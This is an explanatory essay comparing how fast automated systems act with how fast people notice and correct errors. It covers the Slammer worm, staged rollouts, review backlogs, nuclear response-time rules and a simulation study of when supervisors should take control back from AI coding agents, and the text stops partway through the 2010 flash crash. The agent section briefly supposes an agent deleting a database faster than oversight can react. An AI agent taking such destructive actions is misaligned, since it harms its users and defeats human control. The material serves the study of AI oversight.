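# How fast automated systems decide, how fast people can respond, and how errors spread in between

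## How long people and machines take to notice, decide and act

Software now makes many decisions that people used to make one at a time. Trading programs buy and sell shares, braking systems stop cars, ranking systems choose which posts people see in an app, and language models answer questions that once went to a clerk or a colleague. Most of these decisions need no correction. When one does, the harm depends heavily on how quickly the software repeats the mistake and how long people take to notice and stop it. Psychologists, engineers and economists have each measured some of these times, mostly separately, with results ranging from millionths of a second to years.

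An *automated mediation system* is software that stands between people and an outcome and decides what to show, pass, buy, refuse or do. The term has no settled definition, and this working one is deliberately broad. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on people and machines that share markets, roads and websites, covers only machines that behave like separate participants, such as trading algorithms and social media bots, and excludes recommender systems as infrastructure. The definition here includes both, because a recommender determines much of what its users read even if it never posts anything.

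*Latency* is the time from an input to the system's response to it. *Throughput* is the number of decisions a system or a person completes in a given time. A system with lower latency can still have lower throughput. For example, a lift may reach the top floor in ten seconds but carry far fewer people in an hour than the slower escalator beside it.

The time it takes to deal with an error has three parts. *Detection time* runs from the start of the error until a person or a monitor detects it. *Response time* runs from then until the error stops spreading, and includes diagnosis, decision and action. *Repair time* is the time it then takes to undo the effects, if that is possible. Suppose a shop's website starts charging a wrong price at 9:00, a customer complains at 9:40, an engineer takes the page down at 10:10, and the last refund goes out three weeks later. Detection took 40 minutes,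 response took 30 minutes and repair took three weeks, and better engineers would have shortened only the response.

People supervise automated systems in two main arrangements. With a *human in the loop*, the system may not act until a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, it acts by itself while a person watches and may stop it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the first phrase to aviation, where the person is there to prevent harm; to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises grave acts; and to machine learning, where the person's corrections become training data. The paper uses the phrase more broadly, for anyone who takes an active part in a system's operation. The narrower sense suits questions of speed better, because it separates systems that must wait for a person from systems that a person must react in time to stop.

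### How quickly people react

Simple reaction time, the delay between a signal such as a light and a response such as pressing a button, is the minimum time any deliberate human intervention takes. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) measured it in 1,469 New Zealand adults aged 18 to 65. Each participant watched a screen for about four minutes and clicked a gaming mouse whenever a black-and-white bull's eye flashed to the left or right. The average delay was 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), or 213 after the researchers subtracted the lag of the monitor and mouse. To separate the time spent detecting the flash from the time spent moving the finger, they also measured how fast each person could tap a finger and subtracted that time, which left 131 milliseconds for detection.

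Age added only about half a millisecond per year to reaction time, and the extra time went on movement rather than detection. Other large studies report averages from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds. Woods and colleagues attribute this spread partly to slow computers and software, which can add up to 100 milliseconds to a reading. Their study also bears on supervision, because participants missed about 3% of the flashes even though they knew exactly what to look for, got a new signal every one to two seconds and had nothing else to do.

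An operator who has to pick the right response out of several needs longer. In 1952 the psychologist W. E. Hick arranged ten lamps in a rough circle, wired each to a key under one of the subject's fingers, and recorded how long the subject took to press the matching key when a lamp lit. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick's Law for HCI?*, set out the law that came of it in its usual form:

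*T* = *a* + *b* × *H*, where *H* = log₂ *n*

*T* is the reaction time, *n* is the number of equally likely signals, and *H* is the uncertainty in bits, which is one for two signals, two for four and three for eight. The constants *a* and *b* come from experiment. When some signals are more likely than others, *H* is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the signals, where *p* is the probability of each. A set of alarms therefore has little uncertainty if the same one nearly always sounds.

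Hick got a better fit with log₂(*n* + 1), where the extra 1 accounts for the possibility that no lamp lights. He treated reaction time as proportional to that quantity, at roughly 200 milliseconds a bit. This gives 200 × log₂ 8, or 600 milliseconds, for seven lamps and 200 milliseconds for one lamp. The one-lamp figure is close to what Woods and colleagues measured for a simple reaction six decades later. The slope differs between experiments, and some accounts put the time added by each doubling of the choices nearer 150 milliseconds, but reaction time does rise with the number of choices. In *How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023), 200 people responded to a plus sign that could appear in one, two or four boxes, and reaction time rose at each step.

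The law holds only for simple tasks and a range of about one to four bits. For larger sets of choices it predicts times that are too long, since a trained person seldom takes more than a second, however many signals there are. Practice reduces the time added by each bit. Liu and colleagues cite one experiment in which two months of training cut it from 73 to 23 milliseconds, and another in which, after more than 75,000 trials, people reacted almost as quickly to 1,023 possible signals as to 31. Layout matters as much as practice. When the signal is a vibration under the finger that has to press, extra alternatives add almost no time.

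A person can respond to a familiar alarm with a rehearsed action in well under a second. But the faults that matter most in automated systems are seldom familiar, and nobody has practised responding to them for 75,000 trials.

### Reading, thinking and conferring

Most supervision involves text or figures, so reading speed limits how fast people can do it. Marc Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, a 500-word answer takes just over two minutes to read and a 1,000-word case file takes a little over four. One person could read about 114 such files in an eight-hour day if they took no breaks and spent no time thinking about them.

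Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, looked for a measure that would cover reading, typing, game-playing and remembering alike. They concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits of information a second. The method is to ask how many different actions a person might take in a given time, to count only differences that matter to the task, and to express the result in bits. Their main example is a typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

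2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and 1,000 is very nearly 2^10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a key harder or blinking between two letters doesn't add to the count because neither changes the text.

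The figure of about 10 bits a second is only an order of magnitude. Zheng and Meister give around 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits and for choice-reaction tests (which agrees with Hick's 200 milliseconds a bit), 10 for professional StarCraft players, 18 for memorising a shuffled pack of cards, and between 28 and 45 for reading. The reading figure looks high, because at their allowance of five bits a word it implies some 340 to 540 words a minute, well above Brysbaert's average. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) estimated that the part of the mind that selects what to attend to handles 3 to 4 bits a second. They based this on how accuracy fell as they varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how briefly people saw it.

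The serious objection, about what counts as behaviour, comes from two neuroscientists, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that they argue in a published comment that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information. Walking over rough ground, for example, involves a stream of small corrections that nobody could type out. Sauerbrei has nonetheless called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). The objection matters for a driver steering through a skid, but very little for someone checking an insurance decision or reading a log, because that work is deliberate from start to finish.

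The eyes and other senses take in around a billion bits a second, about a hundred million times the roughly 10 bits a second that people express in their behaviour. Control room screens can therefore show an operator far more information than the operator can use, and adding another screen does not raise the operator's rate of response.

Deliberation is harder to time than reaction, because people stop thinking when they are satisfied or when time runs out. Intelligence tests give a rough idea of the scale. In the test that Borter and colleagues used, participants had four minutes to complete 15 series and three minutes to complete 15 matrices, or 16 and 12 seconds per puzzle. These are limits set by the test's designers, and some people did not finish. The puzzles were also small and self-contained, with five answers to choose from, whereas an engineer facing an unexplained fault has no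 such list.

A team brings more knowledge than one person, but its members have to share it by speaking. Zheng and Meister cite 160 words a minute as a recommended pace for presentations that listeners can follow comfortably. At that pace, five people who speak for two minutes each take ten minutes and contribute about 320 words each, less than a page. Reaching those people also takes time, and at three in the morning it may be the longest step.

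Institutions often take months or years to act. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the American road safety regulator dealt with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay attentive. The first fatal American crash involving Autopilot came in 2016. The regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles. By April 2024 the regulator had opened a new investigation, partly into whether the recall had worked. The seven years before the recall were partly a result of the software changing and evidence having to build up crash by crash. Almost none of the delay came from delivering the remedy, which was a software update sent over the air.

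### Why watching is slower than doing

Laboratory reaction times are measured in people who are already working on the task, which the supervisor of an automated system usually isn't. Someone steering a car or entering orders by hand is already following the situation and has a hand on the controls. A supervisor must first notice that something has changed, then work out what is happening, and only then choose a response and act. When an automated car prompts its driver to take over, these steps take seconds, compared with a fifth of a second for a laboratory reaction.

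When people keep watch for a long time, noticing suffers first. In Norman Mackworth's 1948 study, *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, subjects watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Mackworth's signals were faint and infrequent, as real faults often are, whereas the bull's eyes in the reaction test were unmistakable and came every second or two.

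*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it, makes this worse. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction. They say that users affected by the bias also watch less closely, so the bias delays noticing as well as distorting judgement. In their Tesla examples, the driver in the 2016 crash was watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. A few weeks earlier, Tesla's president had tested the system and written that he grew so comfortable, while busy with emails and calls, that he drove past his exits.

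Another of their cases shows that more time does not correct automation bias if people don't use it to question the system. The British Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system and wrongfully prosecuted 736 of the people who ran its local branches. Officials did not have to decide within a second, or even a week. They had substantial evidence that the system was at fault but preferred to believe that hundreds of branch managers had turned to theft.

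The third difficulty builds up over years. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described it in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, most importantly taking over when the automation fails. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has mostly watched will be out of practice when a failure occurs, just when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. The first generation of supervisors may cope because they once did the work by hand, but their successors will not have had that experience.

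Bainbridge also argued that if a computer has the job because it can weigh more factors than a person can, and do it faster, then a person cannot check in real time that it is weighing them correctly. A supervisor can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. Training can help with fading skills, but it cannot solve this problem, because even a perfectly alert and practised operator would be too slow to follow the individual decisions.

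Mitchell and colleagues extend the argument to AI agents, programs that take many steps towards a goal on their own. They argue that long use of agents erodes the abilities people need to oversee them well, and connect this to a familiar finding in psychology that people do not easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to slow analysis in the middle of a task. Their paper is a position paper, and its evidence on agents comes from early studies and developers' accounts of their own work, including the "approval fatigue" that sets in when an agent keeps asking for permission. Older findings from industry and aviation support the general pattern better than anything yet published about agents.

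Keeping a human in the loop, so that a person must approve each action, partly avoids the problem of inattention because the approver has a reason to stay alert. But the whole system slows to that person's pace, and the temptation to approve actions without checking them grows with the number of requests.

### How quickly machines respond

Trading systems are the fastest of the automated systems that act between people and an outcome. Around 2000, an automated trade took several seconds to execute. By 2010, the fastest firms traded in milliseconds and even microseconds (millionths of a second), so the time signals took to travel between cities had become a serious obstacle. Light takes nearly 4 milliseconds to cover the roughly 1,150 kilometres between New York and Chicago, and it travels more than 30% slower in glass fibre. Firms built chains of microwave towers to save the difference, which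 is under 2 milliseconds. Legislators have used a much longer threshold to define high-speed trading. Italy's 2013 tax applied to share transactions that lasted less than half a second, in which time a person can press a button twice.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, 2022) measured how closely trading firms race one another. When a share's price moves, offers at the old price stay open for an instant. Some firms rush to take them while the firms that made them rush to cancel, and whoever reaches the exchange first wins. Ordinary market data record only the winners, so the study reconstructed the races from the London Stock Exchange's 2015 message records, which also include failed attempts. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about one race a minute. The most common length was 5 to 10 microseconds, and races accounted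 for about a fifth of all trading volume.

A human reaction of 213 milliseconds lasts as long as about 21,000 races of 10 microseconds each. The length of a race is the gap between rival messages, so it shows how small a lead decides the outcome, not the whole time from the news to the order. People take no part in either interval, but they write the rules beforehand and study the results later.

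Car control software works on an intermediate timescale. It repeatedly reads the sensors, compares the car's state with the desired one, and adjusts the brakes or steering. If this loop runs 100 times a second, each pass has 10 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 28 centimetres. The car travels about 6 metres during a simple human reaction and, on Hick's figures, nearly 17 metres while a person chooses among seven responses, all before the brakes take effect.

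Ranking content is slower than either, but users rarely notice. Twitter, now X, reported in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (2023) that its system took under 1.5 seconds on average to gather, score and select posts each time someone opened the feed. That is several times slower than a person's reaction to a light. The company also said the process ran about five billion times a day, or some 58,000 times a second.

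A language model produces its answer piece by piece, so its speed takes two numbers: the wait before the first word appears, and the number of words a second after that. (Engineers count in tokens, which are fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word.) The time for a complete answer follows from both:

total time = wait for the first word + (words in the answer ÷ words per second)

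The wait and the writing speed vary with the model, the length of the question and the load on the provider's computers. As a hypothetical example, if the first word appears after 1 second and the model then writes 50 words a second, it finishes a 500-word answer after 11 seconds. A person needs about two minutes more to read it. The model is writing 3,000 words a minute, over twelve times Brysbaert's reading speed.

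A reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it replies, takes much longer to start its answer. If it first writes 3,000 words of working at about 50 words a second, the user waits an extra minute, and the full answer takes 71 seconds. A person who knows the subject might reply to the same question in five seconds.

### Two separate advantages

The reasoning model in that example is slower than the expert and still does vastly more work, because many copies of it run at the same time. Queueing theory has a simple rule for this, known as Little's law. For a system in steady operation:

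throughput = decisions in progress ÷ time per decision

An expert who handles one question at a time and takes five seconds over each completes 12 a minute. A service that takes a minute over each question but works on a million at once completes about 16,700 a second, or 1.4 billion a day. If the model's thinking time doubles, doubling the number of copies keeps throughput the same. The operator can increase throughput by paying for more machines, but latency still depends on how hard the problem is and how fast the hardware runs.

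An office can also hire more people, and the same rule shows how many it would need. Reading a 500-word answer takes 126 seconds, so having a person read each of those 16,700 answers a second would require about 2.1 million people reading at all times, not counting time to check facts.

Low latency and high throughput make supervision ineffective in different ways. A system with low latency finishes before anyone can step in, even if it acts only once a year. Examples include emergency brakes and the auction programs that Tsvetkova and colleagues describe, which bid at the last moment so that human rivals have no time to respond. People can only set limits on such a system in advance or deal with the consequences afterwards.

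High throughput alone still lets a person inspect any single case. The user of a slow reasoning model has plenty of time to check one answer, but nobody can check them all, so an error that shows up once in ten thousand answers may go on for a long time before two people who have seen it compare notes. People have to rely on sampling, automatic monitors and complaints to find such errors, and detection time matters more than how quickly anyone reacts. Some systems combine high throughput with decisions faster than a person can make. Trading systems are the clearest example, with microsecond races that recur all day across a hundred shares.

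The table sets the human and machine figures side by side. Rows marked "arithmetic" rest on the assumptions given above and are not measurements.

| Time | What happens in it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 5–10 microseconds | The most common length of a trading race in London | Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, data from 2015 |
| 4 milliseconds | Light travels from New York to Chicago | Arithmetic |
| 10 milliseconds | A vehicle control loop makes one pass, at 100 a second | Arithmetic |
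| 131 milliseconds | A person detects a flash | Woods and colleagues |
| 213 milliseconds | A person detects a flash and presses a button | Woods and colleagues |
| 600 milliseconds | A person picks the right one of seven keys | Arithmetic from Hick's law, as in Liu and colleagues |
| Under 1.5 seconds | Twitter's software assembles a user's feed | Twitter's own figure, 2023 |
| 11 seconds | A language model writes 500 words | Arithmetic |
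| 12–16 seconds | Time allowed for one small reasoning puzzle | Test limits in Borter and colleagues |
| 71 seconds | A reasoning model works through a problem and writes 500 words | Arithmetic |
| 2 minutes | A person reads 500 words | Arithmetic from Brysbaert's average |
| 10 minutes | Five people each speak for two minutes | Arithmetic |
| 30 minutes | A watcher begins to miss noticeably more rare signals | Mackworth |
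| 4 months | A regulator moves from a recall to an investigation of whether it worked | Kahn and colleagues |

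## How an error grows while people are still responding

An error can grow in five ways while people are responding. It may add the same harm every second, copy itself, reach every machine at once, overwhelm the people who check for it, or get worse because people correct it too late. Each pattern has a simple formula for how much a faster human response would help. Real incidents often mix several patterns.

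### Errors that add up steadily

The simplest case is a system that repeats one mistake at a constant rate:

harm = errors per second × harm per error × (detection time + response time)

The shop that charged a wrong price took 40 minutes to notice and another 30 to respond, or 4,200 seconds in all. If it sold one item every ten seconds and overcharged £5 each time, it overcharged customers by £2,100 in total (0.1 sales per second × £5 × 4,200 seconds). With the same overcharge and the same delay, a retailer making 20 sales a second would overcharge its customers by £420,000.

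Every minute saved before the errors stop is worth the same amount, £6,000 for the large retailer. An alarm that cut detection from 40 minutes to 5 would save £210,000, while engineers who worked twice as fast would save £90,000. Repair time isn't in the formula because no new errors occur during repair, but each error may do more harm if customers wait weeks for their money.

### Errors that copy themselves

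Some errors produce more of themselves. While they have plenty of targets, their number doubles at a regular interval:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

If *N*₀ errors double in number every *d* minutes, there are *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* minutes. One error that doubles every ten minutes becomes 64 in an hour and 4,096 in two. Growth slows as the targets run out.

Ordinary faults seldom leave records good enough to measure *d*, so this section uses an attack whose growth researchers measured, the Slammer worm of January 2003. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw Slammer exploited in SQL Server, the company's database software.

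Slammer began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, give or take a second. After about three minutes the worm was sending more than 55 million probes a second, and within ten minutes it had infected over 90% of vulnerable machines. The researchers recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, which they treat as a minimum because their monitors could not see every copy.

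Slammer's speed came from its design. The worm fitted into a single packet of 404 bytes and needed no reply, so each copy could send packets as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. An earlier worm, Code Red, had to open a connection to each address it tried and wait for a reply, so network latency limited its speed, and the number of machines it infected took 37 minutes to double.

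Starting from one machine, the doubling formula gives 12 infected machines after 30 seconds, 133 after one minute and about 2.4 million after three. Only some 75,000 vulnerable machines were there to infect, so the formula needs a ceiling, *M*:

*N*(*t*) = *M* ÷ (1 + (*M*/*N*₀ − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*d*))

This is the logistic curve, and Slammer followed it closely at first. With *M* at 75,000, the curve gives about 14,000 infections after two minutes and 72,700, or 97%, after three. The exact number at three minutes is unknown, but it was probably lower because the worm's own traffic had filled many networks and slowed its spread. A person who noticed the worm at once and blocked it in one minute might have confined it to a few hundred machines, but if blocking it took three minutes, the fastest growth would already have been over.

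Many network operators responded well by ordinary standards, blocking the worm's packets within an hour. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), a later article by the same researchers, explains that the blocking relieved congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. In an hour, the number of machines infected with Code Red would only have tripled. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, yet its traffic alone disabled cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights and shut down data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms have to be automatic.

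People can also help an error spread. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe an online cryptocurrency market where traders copied a bot's purchases. If the bot had bought by mistake, switching it off would not have reversed the purchases people had chosen to make in response.

### One fault in every copy

A common fault does not need to copy itself, because the system's owner delivers it. The harm depends on how far the delivery has got:

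harm = harm per copy × copies that received the fault before anyone noticed and stopped the delivery

Suppose a company sends an update to a million machines at 50,000 a minute. If its engineers take 15 minutes to notice that the update crashes the machines and 10 more to halt it, every machine will already have received it, because the rollout takes only 20 minutes. If they halted it within 10 minutes of the start, they would spare half the machines. This is how computers around the world could fail together in 2024, after the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file.

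With a staged rollout, the same company could send the update to 10,000 machines and wait an hour before continuing. The slower engineers would have 35 minutes to spare, and the fault would reach 1% of the machines. But the pause helps only with faults that appear within the hour. A fault triggered on a later date will pass through every stage unnoticed and then affect all the machines at once.

### More cases than people can review

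When a system sends doubtful cases to people, the people can become the part that fails. If cases arrive faster than reviewers finish them, then:

backlog = (cases arriving per hour − cases reviewed per hour) × hours

At the average reading speed, one reviewer can read at most about 14 files of 1,000 words an hour, so ten reviewers can read 140. If 200 files arrive each hour, the backlog grows by 60 an hour and reaches 480 after an eight-hour day. A file that arrives at that point waits nearly three and a half hours, although reading it takes four minutes. If arrivals then fall to 100 an hour, the team can clear only 40 old files an hour and needs another 12 hours to catch up. Requests for remote help from driverless cars in San Francisco piled up in the same way in 2025.

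Queues form even when reviewers are fast enough on average, because cases arrive irregularly. In the simplest textbook model, with random arrivals and random reviewing times, the average time from arrival to completion is:

average time = 1 ÷ (cases one reviewer can finish per hour − cases arriving per hour)

If one reviewer can finish 14 cases an hour, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is under nine minutes when 7 arrive per hour and a full hour when 13 do. A manager who keeps reviewers busy 93% of the time therefore gets slower responses and has almost no spare capacity when a fault doubles the number of cases. Reviewers can shorten the queue by approving cases without reading them, which makes the backlog look healthy while errors pass through.

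### Corrections that come too late

People sometimes notice an error and act on it, but on the basis of old information. Someone in a shower with a long pipe turns the tap towards hot, feels nothing, turns it further and is scalded. The simplest equation for this is:

*x*′(*t*) = −*K* × *x*(*t* − *τ*)

Here *x* is the distance from the target, *x*′ is how fast that distance is changing, and *τ* is the delay. *K* is the strength of the correction. If *K* is 0.1 per second, the person removes, each second, a tenth of the error that existed *τ* seconds ago. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, gives the thresholds for *K* = 1, and changing the unit of time extends them to any *K*:

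- If *Kτ* is at most 1/e, about 0.37, the error shrinks steadily to zero.
- If *Kτ* is between 0.37 and π/2, about 1.57, the correction overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last.
- If *Kτ* is above π/2, each swing is larger than the last.

The upper limit is the value of *Kτ* at which a swing neither grows nor shrinks. Substituting *x* = e^(*iωt*) into the equation gives *iω* = −*K*e^(−*iωτ*). The real part gives cos *ωτ* = 0, so *ωτ* = π/2, and the imaginary part then gives *ω* = *K*. So *Kτ* = π/2, and a full swing lasts 2π/*ω*, which is four times the delay.

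With a delay of 10 seconds, the error dies out only if *K*, the fraction of the displayed error that the operator tries to remove each second, is below 0.157. To avoid any overshoot, *K* must be 0.037 or less. An operator who tries to remove a fifth of the displayed error each second will therefore make it grow, with swings lasting roughly 40 seconds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the 0.157 limit would be 50 times higher.

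A delay that varies can lower the limit for smooth correction further. For one common distribution, in which most delays are short and a few are long, Haskovec cites a result that correction avoids overshoot only if *K* times the average delay is at most 1/4. With an average delay of 10 seconds, *K* can be at most 0.025.

Plant roots appear to show the same effect. *Delayed control driven oscillations in plant roots* (Noronha, Kaneko and Fujimoto, 2026) examines *Arabidopsis*, a small weed whose roots grow in waves on a uniform gel. The root senses within about a minute that it is off the vertical, but takes about two hours to build up the chemical difference that bends it back. The researchers modelled the bending with a response that levels off when the error is large, which stops the swings from growing without limit. Each full swing took about four times the delay, or about eight hours,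 both with this response curve and with three others they tried. In photographs of real roots, the waves were about as long as the delay and growth speed implied. However, the waves were much clearer on tilted plates than on vertical ones, and other researchers attribute them partly to twisting.

Institutions also act on old figures. If a benefits office overcorrects its fraud checks based on results that are two months old, the checks can swing between lax and harsh about every eight months.

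### When to take control back from an AI agent

An AI agent's mistakes may multiply within a single task. A coding agent that misreads a failing test edits the wrong file, and the result of that edit then misleads its next diagnosis. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, built a model of when a supervisor should step in. It uses a Hawkes process, a formula in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another:

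incident rate now = baseline rate + a fading contribution from each past incident

The total number of incidents depends on how many more each one triggers on average. If the average is 0.5, one original incident leads to a total of two, including itself. If it is 0.9, the total is ten, and above 1 the chain can grow without limit. The Slammer worm's average was far above 1 until it ran short of targets and network capacity.

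Yan and colleagues tested whether past incidents help predict new ones in two sets of records from real agents. One set contained 163 coding sessions, and they held back 78 of these, containing 52 incidents, for testing. The other contained 9,017 decisions and 270 failures. In both sets, a model given the history predicted better than a model without it. The researchers call these analyses exploratory, and their labels for the coding incidents are provisional. Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error caused the next, since a hard stretch of work could produce several independent errors. In an experiment they cite, researchers planted errors in a language model's earlier steps and found that its later steps became less accurate. This supports a causal link more directly, but the effect was absent in the tested versions that reason before they answer.

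Their model has two modes. In one, a person directs the work with AI assistance and chooses how much of it to check. In the other, the AI works alone under a light automatic safeguard. The researchers assume that the supervisor sees every incident promptly, that older incidents matter less, and that checking makes an incident less likely to trigger others but no less severe. They then trained a learning program in a simulation to weigh progress against staff time, checking, unstable results and handovers.

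The program learned to adjust control as incidents occurred, rather than to intervene after a fixed number of them. After incidents during autonomous work, it raised the rate at which control passed to the person. During quiet periods under human direction, it reduced checking and handed control back to the AI more readily. When runs started with the AI in charge, people held control for 0.9% of the time if incidents triggered others at half the standard strength, 46.4% at the standard strength and 73.6% at one and a half times that strength. The fixed cost of human control mattered about as much, and raising it from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard level cut the human share from 76.0% to 13.7%. The mixed policy scored better than leaving the AI permanently in charge, but only slightly better than permanent human control.

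All these results on control come from a simulation in which the researchers assumed that checking works. Nobody has tested the policy on a real agent with a real supervisor. The model covers only a single agent, and evidence on groups of agents conflicts. Yan and colleagues cite one study in which false statements and some true information faded as agents passed them on, and another in which a single planted error led to widespread agreement on a falsehood.

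For questions of speed, the model's larger gap is that it leaves out detection time. The researchers acknowledge that incidents could accumulate before anyone sees them, and leave this for later work. The model also has no emergency stop. The program sets only the rate of handovers, so individual waits vary. At a rate of one per ten minutes, the average wait is ten minutes, and more than a third of handovers take longer. If an agent can delete a database in a second, some protection against it has to work during that wait.

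### Protection that lasts as long as people need

Nuclear engineers have long had to decide what should happen between the start of a fault and the moment when people are ready to deal with it. Their answer is to make the automatic protection last:

time the protection holds ≥ detection time + response time + a margin

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sets out how quickly safety systems should respond in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors. If a fault develops in less than about 30 minutes, safety systems should start automatically, and nobody should need to act for approximately 30 minutes. This affects the size of the equipment as well as its controls. For example, a plant may need enough cooling water to last that long without an operator opening another supply. When engineers calculate whether the plant would survive such an accident, they don't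 count on anything operators do in the first half hour.

The association of western European nuclear regulators also sets 30 minutes for reactors, but counts from the start of the fault, whereas ONR counts from when the operator receives an indication. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant, where someone may have to receive instructions and walk to a valve.

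ONR bases the rule on the view that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms at once and don't yet understand the situation. ONR acknowledges in its guide that the 30 minutes did not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. An estimate from such an analysis would differ for every fault and plant. The round number instead pushes designers to build systems large enough that nobody has to hurry. Operators may still act early if they can help, for instance by starting a safety system that has failed to start, but the design should prevent them from switching off a system that is responding correctly.

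In 1984, the American Nuclear Society tried to be more exact, with a standard that gave designers simple time limits for deciding between operator action and automatic protection. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a paper from General Electric, describes the standard's margins as conservative. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2014) reports the times in the 1994 edition, which allows more time for rarer events. In the table, *n* is the number of separate manipulations, such as turning a switch, that the action requires.

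| Expected frequency of the event, per reactor | Diagnosis | Action | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | 5 minutes | 1 + *n* minutes | 7 minutes |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 minutes | 3 + *n* minutes | 14 minutes |
| Once in 100 to a million years | 20 minutes | 5 + *n* minutes | 26 minutes |

The figures come from measurements of crews in simulators. Lee and colleagues at the Korean engineering company KEPCO E&C argue that a flat 30 minutes is too cautious for common events and makes calculations overstate the consequences. But others could not easily check the shorter times. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had been looking for a time criterion since 1978 (*Item B-17*). In 1995 its staff proposed to settle the matter with the 1994 standard, but the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety objected because the technical basis was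 not available for review. The standard's current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out methods for calculating and validating the time each action requires.

At the Salem plant in New Jersey, the procedure for a leak required operators to switch the emergency cooling from a storage tank to recirculated water before the tank ran out, which took more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the plant's owner changed the procedure, leaving them 11.3 minutes. According to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the owner lacked adequate evidence that operators could finish in time in the worst case, when a valve failed to close by itself. The training simulator could not reproduce that failure, and the owner's analysis did not account for operator mistakes. The standard also permits manual action only where one wrong manipulation would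 not take the plant outside its design requirements.

ONR accepts less than 30 minutes when the person is already engaged in the task and the response is simple. Its example is a crane driver, who has a hand on the controls, faces only a few possible faults and can deal with all of them by stopping the crane. A software supervisor can work under similar conditions, but only if stopping is safe. Network operators could block Slammer's packets without much harm because few essential services used the same channel. If the worm had travelled through ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic could have done more damage than the worm.

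## The stock market flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the automatic pauses that followed

On the afternoon of Thursday 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and regained most of the loss within half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated this "flash crash" together. Their staff's report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), sets out the sequence of events. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary, which gives some times to the second.

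The fall began in the E-Mini, a futures contract on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. SPY, a fund traded on the stock exchanges, follows the same index. When the two prices drift apart, traders known as arbitrageurs buy the cheaper one and sell the other, which normally brings the prices back together. On 6 May this trading spread the fall from futures to shares.

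### The afternoon by the clock

Prices were already falling that day because investors feared that Greece would default on its debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 big companies, was down about 2.5%. Buyers were also becoming scarce. An exchange lists standing offers to buy and sell in its order book, and their total value is the market's depth. On the buying side of the E-Mini, depth had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

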